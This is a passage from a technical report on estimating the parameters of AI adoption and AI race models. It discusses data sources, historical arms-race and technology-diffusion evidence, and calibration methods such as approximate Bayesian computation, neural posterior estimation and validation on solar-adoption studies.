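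The expenditure totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also don't correspond to the agents in a race model, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power and the cost of building it appears in other companies' accounts. When Google, Meta and Amazon all raise their spending plans in the same quarter, a modeller can't tell from expenditure alone whether they are reacting to each other or to the same rise in demand.

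| Record | Unit | Readings | Breaks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms with employees | Every two weeks since September 2023 | New questions in November 2025 and October 2026 |
| Eurostat | Firms with 10 or more employees | Yearly since 2021 | No survey in 2022 |
| Household survey used by Allen | Workers | Quarterly since August 2024 | Generative AI only |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | Published since 2023 | The customer base changes |
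| Yu and colleagues | Large listed companies | Yearly, 2016–2025 | Companies join and leave the index |
| METR | AI models | Selected models since 2019 | New tasks in January 2026, correction in March, ceiling of 16 hours |
| Epoch AI | AI models | Major releases | Past values change between editions |
| Capital expenditure | Listed companies | Quarterly | Not only AI, plans change |

FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its time-use survey for two years from January 2027. The questions would link AI use to a diary of what people did during the day, which could help show how much activity reported "use" represents.

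### Borrowing from older races and technologies

No AI series covers a complete adoption curve or a finished race, so modellers may look for parameters in records of earlier technologies. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers the adoption of more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

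Fifteen technologies in 166 countries give up to 2,490 technology-country pairs, but these are far from independent. Neighbouring countries copy each other, a world war disrupts them all at once, and many machines could spread only after electricity had. The effective sample size for estimating how fast a new technology spreads is therefore closer to 15 than to 2,490. The sample also favours successful technologies, because statistical offices rarely count those that fail. These data could provide a wide prior for the speed of adoption, but they don't cover precautions or prizes.

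Arms races look more relevant, but the evidence is thinner. Lewis Fry Richardson modelled two sides that raise their military budgets in response to each other. His *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939) compares the model with the combined budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The four yearly increases lie close to a straight line, as the model predicts. The fit is striking, but it rests on four points from one race, and historians remember that race because it ended in a world war.

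Studies of larger samples have the same problem. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 disputes between great powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and in only 3 of the other 71. But Wallace counted several pairs of countries in the same world war as separate wars. When Diehl (1983) changed the set of disputes and the measure of an arms race, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. These data bear on how states respond to a rival's spending and how often disputes escalate, but they don't measure the setback probability in the race game, which is the chance that a developer ruins itself by skipping precautions.

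Ten states have built nuclear weapons, but several had help from other states or spied on them, so there are fewer than ten independent cases. The US Department of Defense has listed 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The list gives a rough accident rate for one state, but it doesn't show how much faster the programme could have gone with fewer precautions. The first nuclear race is better evidence about states' beliefs about their rivals, since the United States was racing a German programme that turned out to be far from building a bomb.

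Commercial races provide more data per case, but usually from only one industry. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, used internal records from ten pharmaceutical companies and found that each company's research investment was only weakly related to its rivals' investment. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive makers innovated more when they were behind the leader. The findings differ between the two industries, and a modeller has little basis for saying which one AI resembles.

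The most useful substitute may be a race between scientists. Biologists deposit the protein structures they work out in a public database, which records dates and measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising structures attracted more competition and that researchers finished them faster and at lower quality. The race game assumes this same trade-off between speed and care, and the dates could inform a prior for the speed advantage, s.

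Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* (2025) uses the same database to estimate how much the loser of a race receives. It compares teams that narrowly won or lost over a thousand races to publish the same structure, and finds that the losers still received about 45% of the combined citations. In the race game, a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival gets nothing. If it instead finished later and received 45% of the prize, the setback probability above which Safe spreads without regulation would fall from 0.78 to about 0.40 (for s = 1.5), and most of the conflict zone would disappear. The 45% figure is probably too high for AI, because citations are not profits and the database only includes races in which the loser had nearly finished. But setting the loser's share to zero is also an empirical assumption, and there is less evidence for it.

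## Fitting parameters by comparing simulated and observed output

Adoption surveys measure how many firms use AI, but not p or q, so a modeller has to infer which parameter values could have produced the observed adoption. The methods for doing this all compare simulated output with the data, but they differ in how they choose which parameter values to try and how they use the comparison.

### Two explanations for the same adoption rate

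In the adoption model from the start of this report, a firm without the tool adopts it with probability p + q × share. If the population is so large that chance averages out, the share of firms that newly adopt in each period is

(p + q × share) × (1 − share).

Here are the total shares for two pairs of parameters, starting from zero:

| Period | p = 0.02, q = 0.4 | p = 0.029, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
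| 1 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 28% | 16% |

Firms copy each other under the first pair but not under the second. The third-period share alone is not enough to tell which pair is right, yet their sixth-period forecasts are 12 points apart. Many other pairs also give a third-period share of 8.5%, such as p = 0.025 with q = 0.155, which gives a sixth-period forecast of 20%.

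The earlier shares differ, so a modeller with data on many firms could use them to tell the pairs apart. With 100 firms, the difference in the first period is about one firm, while the standard deviation due to chance is 1.4 firms. Suppose 2, 3 and then 4 firms adopt, which are roughly the closest whole numbers to the first column. That record is 1.5 times as probable under the first pair as under the second, so a modeller who initially gave each pair a 50% probability would raise the probability of copying to 60%. If 20, 30 and then 40 firms out of 1,000 had adopted, the record would be 56 times as probable under the first pair.

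This example is simple enough for a modeller to calculate the likelihoods. Doing so is impractical for most agent-based models, at least when the data are totals rather than individual choices, so modellers use the methods below.

### The method of simulated moments

A moment is a summary statistic such as an average or a variance. The modeller starts with a list of observed statistics, m_obs, and for each candidate set of parameters θ runs the model many times and averages the same statistics to get m_sim(θ). The distance between them is

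J(θ) = [m_sim(θ) − m_obs]ᵀ W [m_sim(θ) − m_obs],

where W is a matrix of weights. If W has entries only on its diagonal, J is simply the sum of each squared difference times its weight. A search algorithm then looks for the θ with the smallest J. The result is a single best set of parameters, usually with standard errors.

Without suitable weights, a statistic in billions of dollars would swamp one that lies between 0 and 1. The usual choice is to divide each squared difference by the variance of the statistic, so that noisy statistics count for less. With 100 firms and the first pair of parameters, the standard deviations of the three shares are about 1.4, 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points. Suppose the observed shares are exactly 2.0, 4.7 and 8.5%. The distance for the second pair is then

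(0.9/1.4)² + (1.0/2.5)² + 0 ≈ 0.6.

At the correct parameter values, chance alone would produce an average distance of 3, so the modeller has no grounds for rejecting the second pair. A full matrix also accounts for an early lead carrying over into later shares, which raises the distance to about 0.9, still a small value. If the modeller puts all the weight on the third share, the distance is nearly zero for both pairs.

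Every agent-based model is wrong to some extent, so no parameter values will match all the statistics. The weights therefore also determine which statistics the fitted model matches poorly. A researcher forecasting total adoption might reasonably accept a poor match on adoption by small firms, while one studying small firms would choose different weights and could get a different q from the same data.

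J is noisy because it comes from a limited number of runs, so the search algorithm may settle on parameter values that fit well only by chance. Using the same random draws for every candidate helps. The algorithm can also stop in a local minimum. The standard errors come from the shape of J close to the minimum, so they can badly understate the uncertainty when very different parameter values fit about equally well. Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, mention that an estimate of a financial market model with 15 parameters was very sensitive to assumptions about the noise.

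### Surrogates for slow models

Finding the minimum may take a very large number of runs. Lamperti and colleagues describe a model with five parameters that takes five seconds to run. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes 100,000 runs, or about six days on one processor core. With twenty values per parameter it takes six months, and with a sixth parameter as well, ten years.

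A surrogate is a statistical approximation that predicts the model's result from its parameters without running it. Lamperti and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Draw a large pool of parameter combinations, but don't run the model on them yet.
2. Run the model on a small random subset and label each combination with the result. The label can be a number, such as the distance from the data, or a yes or no, such as whether the output shows a certain pattern.
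3. Train a machine-learning algorithm to predict the label from the parameters.
4. Use its predictions to choose another small batch from the pool, run the model on that batch, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the budget for runs is used up.

The modeller can then apply the surrogate to the entire pool with very little computation and pick out every combination it predicts will match the data. For the adoption model, a good surrogate would find the whole range of pairs that give 8.5% in the third period, whereas the search for a minimum may return only one of them.

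A surrogate is least reliable where a small change in a parameter changes the outcome completely. In an adoption model, for example, such a change may determine whether a technology spreads to everyone or dies out. Many earlier surrogates were Gaussian processes, which fit a smooth surface. Lamperti and colleagues chose boosted decision trees partly because these can represent abrupt changes. Their procedure needs at least one example of the desired behaviour in the first batch. If only one parameter combination in 100,000 produces that behaviour, finding an example takes most of the effort. It seems sensible to rerun the original model at the parameter values selected using the surrogate.

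### Accepting and rejecting runs

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) returns a posterior distribution over parameter values instead of a single best set. In its simplest form, the modeller draws parameter values from the prior, runs the model once, and keeps the values if the simulated statistics are close enough to the observed ones. After many repetitions, the kept values are a sample from an approximate posterior. The method needs no likelihood formula, because parameter values that make the data more probable produce close matches more often.

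We can calculate what ABC would do with the two pairs from the table. Suppose again that 2, 3 and 4 of 100 firms adopt, for a total of 9, and that the modeller runs the model 1,000 times with each pair.

| Rule for keeping a run | Runs kept, p = 0.02, q = 0.4 | Runs kept, p = 0.029, q = 0 | Posterior probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 9 after three periods | 96 | 135 | 42% |
| Exactly 2, 3 and 4 new adopters | 12 | 8 | 60% |

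These are the expected numbers. The same data count slightly against copying if runs only have to match the total, and slightly in favour of it if they have to match the whole sequence. Copying amplifies early luck, which spreads out the totals and makes a run less likely to end at exactly 9. The sequence contains more information, including the rise from 2 to 4, but matching it means discarding 99% of the runs.

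This trade-off gets worse with more data. With two years of monthly figures, practically no run would match exactly, so the modeller has to accept near misses. If the acceptance rule is too loose, the posterior will look much like the prior, and if the modeller keeps every run, the two will be identical. Adding irrelevant statistics also does harm, because the modeller may then reject a run with good parameters for failing to match something unrelated to them.

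The simplest version of ABC in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (Carrella, 2021) ranks all runs by their distance from the data and keeps the closest 10%. It therefore returns a posterior even when no run came close to the data, so a modeller should check the distances of the accepted runs as well as their parameters. More elaborate versions use a regression or a neural network to adjust the accepted parameter values for the remaining mismatch with the data.

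### Training a network to return the posterior

ABC throws away most of its runs. Neural posterior estimation learns from all of them. The modeller draws parameters θ from the prior and simulates an output x for each, which gives a set of pairs. A neural network then learns a probability distribution over parameters for any given output, written q_φ(θ | x), where φ stands for the network's weights. (This q has nothing to do with the q of the adoption model.) Training chooses φ to maximise

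Σ log q_φ(θ_r | x_r)

over all simulated pairs r. The network thus scores well if it assigns high probability to the parameters that really produced each output. After training, the modeller enters the observed data as x and draws parameter values from the resulting distribution.

The network usually represents this distribution with a normalising flow, which takes random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and passes them through a series of learned, reversible transformations. Unlike a best estimate with standard errors, a flow can represent a long, curved ridge of p and q values.

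A network trained in this way works for any output similar to those in its training set, so refitting the model to a new month of data takes seconds. But if the modeller only cares about one dataset, most draws from a wide prior produce output that looks nothing like it. The sequential version works in rounds and draws each new batch of parameters from the current estimate of the posterior for the observed data. The training formula has to correct for this, since otherwise the network would overestimate the probability of the values sampled most often.

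A network can become inaccurate when the simulator changes. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) tests whether a modeller can update an existing network instead of training a new one. One test used a model of traders who switch between forecasting rules. Its "intensity of choice", which determines how strongly traders favour the more successful rule, plays much the same role as selection intensity in the race game. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with this intensity at 120, then changed it to 60 and updated the network with 2,500 new simulations.

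They could calculate the likelihood for this model, so they had a reference posterior to compare with. Updating all of the network's weights gave a median distance from that posterior of 0.14 over 20 repetitions. For a network trained from scratch on the same number of simulations, the distance was 0.71, though they report only one such fit. In a second test, with a model of three asset prices, the corresponding figures were 0.222 and 0.225, so starting from an existing network made almost no difference.

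Zhang and colleagues describe the 2,500 simulations as a quarter of the number used to train from scratch, but this leaves out the 10,000 simulations used to train the original network. Only someone who already has a trained network, or who expects to fit several versions of a model, would run fewer simulations overall. This could apply to adoption models, because they need a new observation rule each time a statistical office changes its question.

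Other networks estimate parameter values directly, without producing a posterior. Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, trained one to estimate the contact rate and the probability of transmission from 60 days of infection counts. They compared it with a version of ABC on 5,000 simulated epidemics and report that it recovered parameters more accurately and was more than ten times as fast. The comparison somewhat favoured the network because the test epidemics came from the same range of parameters as its training data, and a real epidemic's parameters might fall outside that range.

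Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues also found that you can't recover both parameters exactly, because ten contacts a day with a 2% chance of transmission produce about the same epidemic as five contacts with a 4% chance. The same problem would arise in an adoption model with separate parameters for how many peers a firm watches and how much each peer influences it.

If only the product of two parameters affects the curve, a longer record won't reveal their individual values. More data would help with p and q, because those curves eventually diverge. Whether this matters depends on the forecast. Halving everyone's contacts would have the same effect in both epidemics, but a limit of five contacts a day would halve transmission in one and change nothing in the other.

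### Following gradients through the simulation

A model with many parameters is easier to fit if the modeller knows how the output responds to each of them. The simplest method is to run the model with a parameter slightly above and slightly below its current value, but this takes at least two runs per parameter. Automatic differentiation instead calculates the derivatives along with the output by applying the chain rule to every operation in the program. This technique makes it possible to train neural networks with billions of weights.

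Agents' decisions make it harder to use derivatives to fit parameters. If p rises by a tiny amount in the adoption model and the random draws stay the same, every firm will almost certainly decide as before, so the derivative for that run is zero, even though the average number of adopters over many runs rises.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to differentiate a simulation that contains yes-or-no decisions. The simplest leaves the simulation unchanged but calculates the derivative as if each decision were equal to its probability, so that a firm with a 12% chance of adopting counts as 12% of an adopter. The second uses a smoothed version of the decision. The third accounts for the possibility that a decision flips, which gives the correct derivative on average but is very noisy. The fourth is a smoothed version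 of the third, with less noise but some bias.

They tried all four methods on a simulated epidemic with 2,000 people. When everyone could infect everyone else, all four closely matched the derivatives from repeated runs. When each person had only about ten contacts, the simplest method was wrong by orders of magnitude, and the smoothed decision gave derivatives that were far too small. The fourth method drifted away from the correct values after about ten time steps. Only the third stayed accurate, but it took ten times as much computation as the two simplest methods because it averaged ten samples for each estimate.

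A model of AI adoption in which every firm sees the national adoption rate resembles the easy case, but one in which firms watch a few suppliers and competitors looks more like the hard case. A race between five developers matches neither case, but with so few agents, a single decision can change the course of the race. Anyone who fits such a model with gradients should first check the gradients against the results of repeated runs.

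Quera-Bofarull and colleagues then used the gradients to estimate a posterior. They replaced the likelihood with a loss ℓ(θ, y), which measures how far the simulated output is from the data y, and defined

posterior ∝ exp(−ℓ(θ, y)) × prior.

If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, this is the ordinary posterior. They prefer a different loss because ordinary Bayesian methods can become overconfident when the model is wrong. But the width of the posterior then depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten would make the posterior much narrower without any new data, so a 90% interval from this method doesn't necessarily justify 90% confidence.

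Their algorithm adjusts a normalising flow step by step to approximate this posterior. They compared it with a similar algorithm that does not use the model's gradients. On a model of how firms form and a model of agents gathering sugar, the two algorithms did about equally well. On the epidemic model, which had nine parameters, theirs recovered the true values and the other missed a few. In all three cases the model itself generated the data, so these results show that the method can recover parameters when the model is correct.

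Gradient methods can save a lot of computing time. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) reports that calibrating an epidemic model of New York City with 8.4 million agents took 20 minutes instead of 100,000 hours. These are the developer's own figures, and they are inconsistent, since the paper calls this a 3,000-fold improvement but the two times imply a 300,000-fold one. Even a much smaller saving would let modellers repeat a fit many times to check how stable it is.

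Gradients do not help when the data contain too little information to determine the parameters. In the adoption model, raising q from 0 to 0.1 while lowering p from 0.029 to about 0.026 hardly changes the third-period share. A search that tries to match only this share will stop at whichever equally good pair of p and q it reaches first, so the estimate of q depends mostly on where the search began.

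### Can the estimator recover parameters that the modeller already knows?

Carrella compared nine estimation algorithms on 41 simulation models to find a default choice, and concluded that there isn't one. Twenty of the models came from earlier papers on estimation, and 21 were open-source agent-based models from an online library.

The test is one that any modeller can repeat. Run the model several thousand times with random parameters and record the parameters and summary statistics of each run. Then set aside a fifth of the runs, hide their parameters, and ask the algorithm to estimate them from the statistics using only the other runs. Repeat this until every fifth has had its turn. For most of the models, Carrella did this with both 1,250 and 5,000 runs. The score is

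performance = 1 − (total error of the estimates ÷ total error from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the algorithm did no better than someone who ignored the statistics.

The table shows six of the nine algorithms. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and an additive model adds together smooth curves, one for each statistic. The last column gives the number of parameters for which the algorithm's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

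| Algorithm | Parameters on which it was best | Median performance | Parameters with poor intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Additive model | 69 | 0.52 | 6 |
| ABC with a neural network | 33 | 0.50 | 85 |
| ABC with local linear regression | 16 | 0.56 | 16 |
| Linear regression | 11 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Simple ABC | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |

The random forest did best overall but came first for only about a third of the 226 parameters that at least one algorithm could estimate. The best algorithm often differed between parameters of the same model. Switching from the median algorithm to the best one improved performance by 0.23 on average, while quadrupling the number of model runs improved it by only 0.04. ABC with a neural network often gave good estimates, but the intervals around them were far too narrow for many parameters.

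Carrella counts a parameter as unidentified if no algorithm scores at least 0.30 in estimating it. Of the 21 agent-based models, 15 had at least one unidentified parameter (the paper's text gives 14, but its table lists 15). In one case, two parameters controlled the same behaviour. In another, a parameter varied over such a narrow range that it made no visible difference.

One of the 15 models describes how a practice spreads between the employees of an organisation, which is close to the subject of this report. It has only two parameters, and no algorithm scored even 0.1 at estimating one of them, even though the test assumed that the researcher could observe how much adoption by others it would take to persuade each employee. Nobody has such data for AI, so a model of AI adoption fitted to a national total would probably do worse.

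Carrella advises running this test on every new model with at least four algorithms: a random forest, an additive model, and ABC with a neural network and with local linear regression. If all of them score below 0.30, the modeller can be fairly confident that the data will not determine the parameter and should try a wide range of values for it in any forecast. The advice also applies to theoretical models that nobody intends to fit, which include most models of AI races. In the race game, for example, the test should reveal the trade-off between selection intensity and the number of developers.

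The test takes less computation for methods that learn from a fixed set of random runs, because the same runs can serve for every algorithm and every test. Methods that search for the best match need new runs each time. In Carrella's example, testing five search algorithms on 500 simulated datasets, with 1,000 runs per search, takes 2.5 million runs, while testing five algorithms that share a fixed set takes 1,000 (plus, presumably, the 500 test runs). Someone who prefers a search algorithm can still use the fixed-set methods first to find out which parameters can't be recovered.

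### Simulation-based calibration

Recovering parameters well on average doesn't guarantee that a posterior has the right width. Simulation-based calibration checks this. In this name, "calibration" has the forecaster's meaning. Zhang and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the model with this value to produce an artificial dataset.
3. Estimate the posterior from the artificial dataset and draw, say, 999 values from it.
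4. Count how many of the 999 are below the value from the first step. This count is its rank.

If the posteriors are correct, the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 999, so a histogram of the ranks over many repetitions should be flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value will too often be below or above nearly all the draws, and the histogram will be U-shaped. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide. If low ranks are too common, the method tends to overestimate the parameter.

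Zhang and colleagues used this check on a financial market model whose likelihood they could not calculate. They trained a network on one version of the model and applied it to 100 artificial datasets from another. Without updating, the network tended to overestimate the noise in some traders' demand. Its 90% intervals for this parameter contained the true value 83% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% after updating. The check is rather coarse with only 100 datasets. If the ranks are sorted into ten groups, each should contain ten on average, but chance alone could easily produce counts from 5 to 16.

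Checking a method can also take a lot of computation because each updated network focuses on one dataset. Checking it on 100 datasets requires 100 separate updates and about 250,000 simulations.

A method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass this check, because its ranks would be uniform. Something close to this happened with another parameter of the same market model, the one that controls how strongly traders respond to differences in wealth. Its 90% intervals covered about 87% of the prior range, almost the 90% they would have covered if the method had ignored the data. Modellers therefore need to check the width of the posterior as well as the ranks.

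This check can only test the estimator, because every dataset in it comes from the model. Suppose that real firms adopt AI mainly when their software supplier adds it to a product they already use. The adoption model has no suppliers, but an estimator for p and q could still pass the check perfectly, because the artificial firms do copy each other. Given real data, the estimator would return a posterior for q, perhaps a narrow one, even if no firm had copied another. Carrella's test has the same limitation. Carrella points out that testing an estimator means assuming that the model is true, and that validation has to come afterwards.

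## Fitting adoption models to individual decisions or to totals

Estimation methods can find the parameters of a rule, but the modeller has to supply the rule itself. One option is to write down a plausible rule and tune its parameters until the simulated total follows the observed adoption curve. The other is to estimate the rule, before running any simulation, from records of who adopted and who didn't. This needs much better data. Most of the evidence on how the two approaches compare comes from household technologies such as solar panels, for which such data exist.

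### What a total leaves out

Suppose 80 firms don't yet use an AI tool, and 8 of them adopt it this month. Twenty of the 80 have a business partner that already uses it. If partners make no difference, each firm might have a 10% chance of adopting. If firms copy their partners, the chance might be 25% for the 20 firms with such a partner and 5% for the other 60. Both explanations predict 8 adopters on average, so the total gives little evidence about which one is right.

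Suppose the modeller also knows which firms adopted, and that 5 of the 8 had a partner using the tool. This record is about 17 times as probable if firms copy their partners as if they don't. That ratio slightly overstates the evidence for copying, because 25% and 5% are the rates that fit the record best, but the total alone would have provided almost no evidence.

The usual tool for individual records is logistic regression, which assumes that

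probability of adopting = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about a firm or household in a given month, such as the price it faces or the number of neighbours who have already adopted. The b's are the parameters. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of adopting that month, and a score of −3 means about 5%.

The likelihood is easy to calculate here, though it is very hard to calculate from totals alone. For each household and month, the modeller takes the probability that the rule gives to what the household did, then multiplies all these probabilities together. Households leave the sample once they have adopted. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the b's that maximise the product.

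The modeller then gives the estimated rule to simulated agents. Each simulated adoption changes the x's of the neighbours, which affects their chances of adopting in the next month. Errors can grow because the simulation uses its own count of neighbours with the technology instead of the real one. In the small adoption model from the start of this report, raising p and q by 10% raises the sixth-period share by 17%, from 27.7% to 32.5%. A rule that predicts individual decisions well one month ahead can still give a poor forecast, so the modeller has to test the simulation as well as the rule.

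### Rooftop solar in San Diego

*Data-driven agent-based modeling, with application to rooftop solar adoption* (Lakkaraju, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used individual records to forecast the spread of solar panels among households in San Diego County. This was a demanding test because, as the US government energy laboratory NREL points out, the decision to install panels is often idiosyncratic.

The 2015 conference version, also called *Data-driven agent-based modeling, with application to rooftop solar adoption*, combined records of individual adoptions with property assessments. Estimating a decision rule requires data on people who could have adopted but didn't, as well as on those who did.

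Another problem is that there is no record of what panels would have cost non-adopters who never asked for a quote. *Predicting rooftop solar adoption using agent-based modeling* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, used linear regressions to estimate the missing variables for non-adopters. It then fitted a logistic regression to both adopters and non-adopters and used it in the simulation.

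This solution is reasonable but could bias the results. Suppose some households did not adopt because their roofs would have made installation unusually expensive. A regression based on adopters might predict a normal price for these households, and the adoption model would then underestimate the effect of price.

Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated the individual rule from the earlier part of their data, ran the simulation forward, and compared the results with a later sequence of adoptions they had held out. They report that the model forecast the trend successfully and that its uncertainty estimates were meaningful.

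Individual records allow two tests on the later period. The micro test checks whether the rule gave higher probabilities to the households that went on to adopt. The macro test checks whether the total number of adopters fell within the spread of the simulated runs. A rule that gives every household the same probability could pass the macro test but would fail the micro test. A rule could also rank households correctly and still get the total badly wrong, for example because prices fell faster than the modeller assumed.

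When Lakkaraju and colleagues used the model to compare policies, solar subsidies had a rather limited effect, and giving free systems to low-income households was significantly more effective than any subsidy they analysed. The test on later adoptions supports these results less strongly than it supports the forecast of the trend. If few households in the records had received free panels, the model had to extrapolate from how people responded to ordinary differences in price. If it underestimated the effect of price, it would also underestimate the effect of subsidies.

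### The rival model fitted to totals

The San Diego study also included a second agent-based model, with parameters chosen to minimise the mean squared error between simulated and real total adoption. This model was based on one that Palmer and colleagues built for Italy in 2015.

*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) describes the original Italian model, by Palmer and colleagues. Each household's utility is a weighted sum of four parts: the payback period of the panels, their environmental benefit, the household's income, and the number of households in its social network that already have panels. The weights add up to 1, and a household adopts when its utility exceeds a threshold. Palmer and colleagues tuned the parameters to national residential adoption from 2006 to 2011 and used the model to study adoption from 2012 to 2026, but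 they offered no quantitative validation.

The weights and thresholds vary by household type, and Palmer and colleagues used eight types. With three free weights and one threshold per type, they could have had up to 32 numbers to choose. They may well have fixed many of these in advance, but a single national curve over six years can't determine anywhere near 32. It can't even show whether environmental concern or imitation caused the growth if both rose over the period.

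In San Diego, the model based on individual records substantially outperformed the one fitted to totals. Zhang and Vorobeychik attribute the second model's weaker performance to overfitting, meaning its parameters matched chance features of the calibration period that did not recur.

The comparison is limited because the San Diego team, which included Zhang and Vorobeychik, built both models. Palmer and colleagues might have made different choices when adapting theirs to California. The models also differed in both their decision rules and how the team fitted them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using individual data. A cleaner experiment would fit the same rule once to individual decisions and once to totals.

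Italy's later history shows another danger of fitting to one curve. Leocata, Livieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the householder solar panel consumer* that domestic solar power grew quickly before 2012 and more slowly afterwards. The Italian model's calibration period ended just before this slowdown. The model includes subsidies in the payback period, so it could have responded to a subsidy change, but the size of the response would have depended on weights fitted during the boom.

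Leocata and colleagues also fitted their model to the national curve, from 2006 to 2020, but deliberately gave it fewer parameters. Households start out unengaged, become informed, and then adopt panels. In a second version, informed households that want panels can keep putting off the purchase, and they enter a planning stage only once they stop. In this version, policies that shorten the payback period by similar amounts can have different effects on adoption.

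That could be useful for designing subsidies, but the adoption curve records only the final step. A household that procrastinates and one that has never considered solar both count as non-adopters. Evidence that procrastination matters has to come from other sources, and Leocata and colleagues cite a survey of 609 Danish homeowners planning energy renovations. They say they would ultimately like to set the parameters from social and economic knowledge instead of fitting them.

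Adding behaviour to an already fitted model can count the same influence on adoption twice. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) starts from a model of solar panels on dairy farms, where the adoption score is αU + β and U is the economic value of the investment. It keeps the calibrated α and β fixed while adding components based on language models. But β already absorbs everything other than economic value that encouraged or discouraged farmers in the calibration data. If a new component makes farmers wary of debt, and real farmers were already wary, the score could include that reluctance twice. Refitting α and β with the new component switched on would avoid this.

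### How often do modellers use independent data?

Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed 43 empirical agent-based models of how innovations spread. Most of these models use some real data, for instance to give simulated households realistic incomes. Far fewer were tested on data that was not used to calibrate them.

For the six models of farmers who plan their crops by mathematical optimisation, the modellers either reused their calibration data for validation or did no complete validation. Five models used conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product, and none had an independent quantitative test. One of the eight models based on costs, profits or utility, a model of cinema audiences, was compared with a separate survey, but the comparison was largely qualitative.

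At least five of the 43 models did have a quantitative test on independent data:

| What spread | Main data for calibration | Independent test | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-saving devices in Germany | Household survey | Market research on households | No independent data on total adoption |
| Heating systems in Norway | Household survey | Actual choices, individual and total | One country |
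| Solar panels, in a study of rebates | Survey and past adoption | Adoption after the calibration period | Totals and groups, not individuals |
| Water-saving technology in one urban area | First quarter of 2006 | The next two quarters | Very short period |
| Solar panels in San Diego | Individual adoptions and property records | A later sequence of adoptions | One county |

A test over two quarters leaves little time for a technology to spread, so a forecast of no change might also do well. The Norwegian test is more informative because it checked both individual choices and the total.

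Zhang and Vorobeychik recommend maximum likelihood estimation from individual behaviour, a method researchers already use to study how information spreads online. Their criticism of other models is well founded even if one rejects this recommendation. Modellers can hold back the last two years of data for testing, or fail to, whether they fit to totals or to individual records.

### When totals are good enough

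Someone planning an electricity grid may need to know how many solar panels there will be in each county, but not which households will own them. *Forecasting distributed energy resources adoption for power systems* (Willems, Sekar and colleagues, 2022) fitted an extended version of the Bass model to past adoption in US counties. Over two years, its forecasts of the number of systems per county were off by 19% on average. This shows that useful forecasts don't always require individual records, though the result can't be compared directly with the San Diego one.

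One detail of their method would also matter for AI. The Bass model, as Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write it, multiplies the adoption curve by m, the number of people who will ever adopt. Early totals say very little about m. In the version with monthly or yearly steps, the first case below has the same parameters as the small adoption model:

| | Everyone eventually adopts | Half eventually adopt |
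|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.02 and 0.40 | 0.04 and 0.42 |
| Share after 3 periods | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Share after 6 periods | 28% | 25% |
| Final share | 100% | 50% |

Willems and colleagues estimated the size of the market separately, from technical and economic data. A modeller of AI adoption could similarly try to estimate how many firms have work that AI could do at an acceptable cost, although this number changes as the technology improves. Waiting to infer it from the adoption curve is not very practical. Zhang and Vorobeychik cite the criticism that the Bass model needs plenty of data from around the time adoption accelerates, and is less useful once those data exist.

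Total adoption is a poor test of a model's explanation of why people adopt. *Determinants of spatio-temporal patterns of energy technology adoption* (Robinson and Rai, 2015) compared versions of a model of household solar adoption in Austin, Texas. A version that considered only finances predicted total adoption well, but the model also needed attitudes and social ties to reproduce where adopters lived and who they were. A modeller who checked only the total could have wrongly concluded that social ties didn't matter.

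The same could happen with AI, so a modeller who has only the existing data should also compare the results by industry, region and firm size. This test is weaker than one on individual firms, but it rules out more explanations than a single curve does.

### Firms that copy successful neighbours

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, the demonstration model from the start of this report, simulates 1,000 firms for 100 periods. Under the crowd rule, a firm adopts digital technology when the share of its network neighbours that are digital reaches its threshold. Under the success rule, it counts only neighbours with a higher valuation than its own. In a third version, firms ignore their neighbours and each has a fixed chance of adopting.

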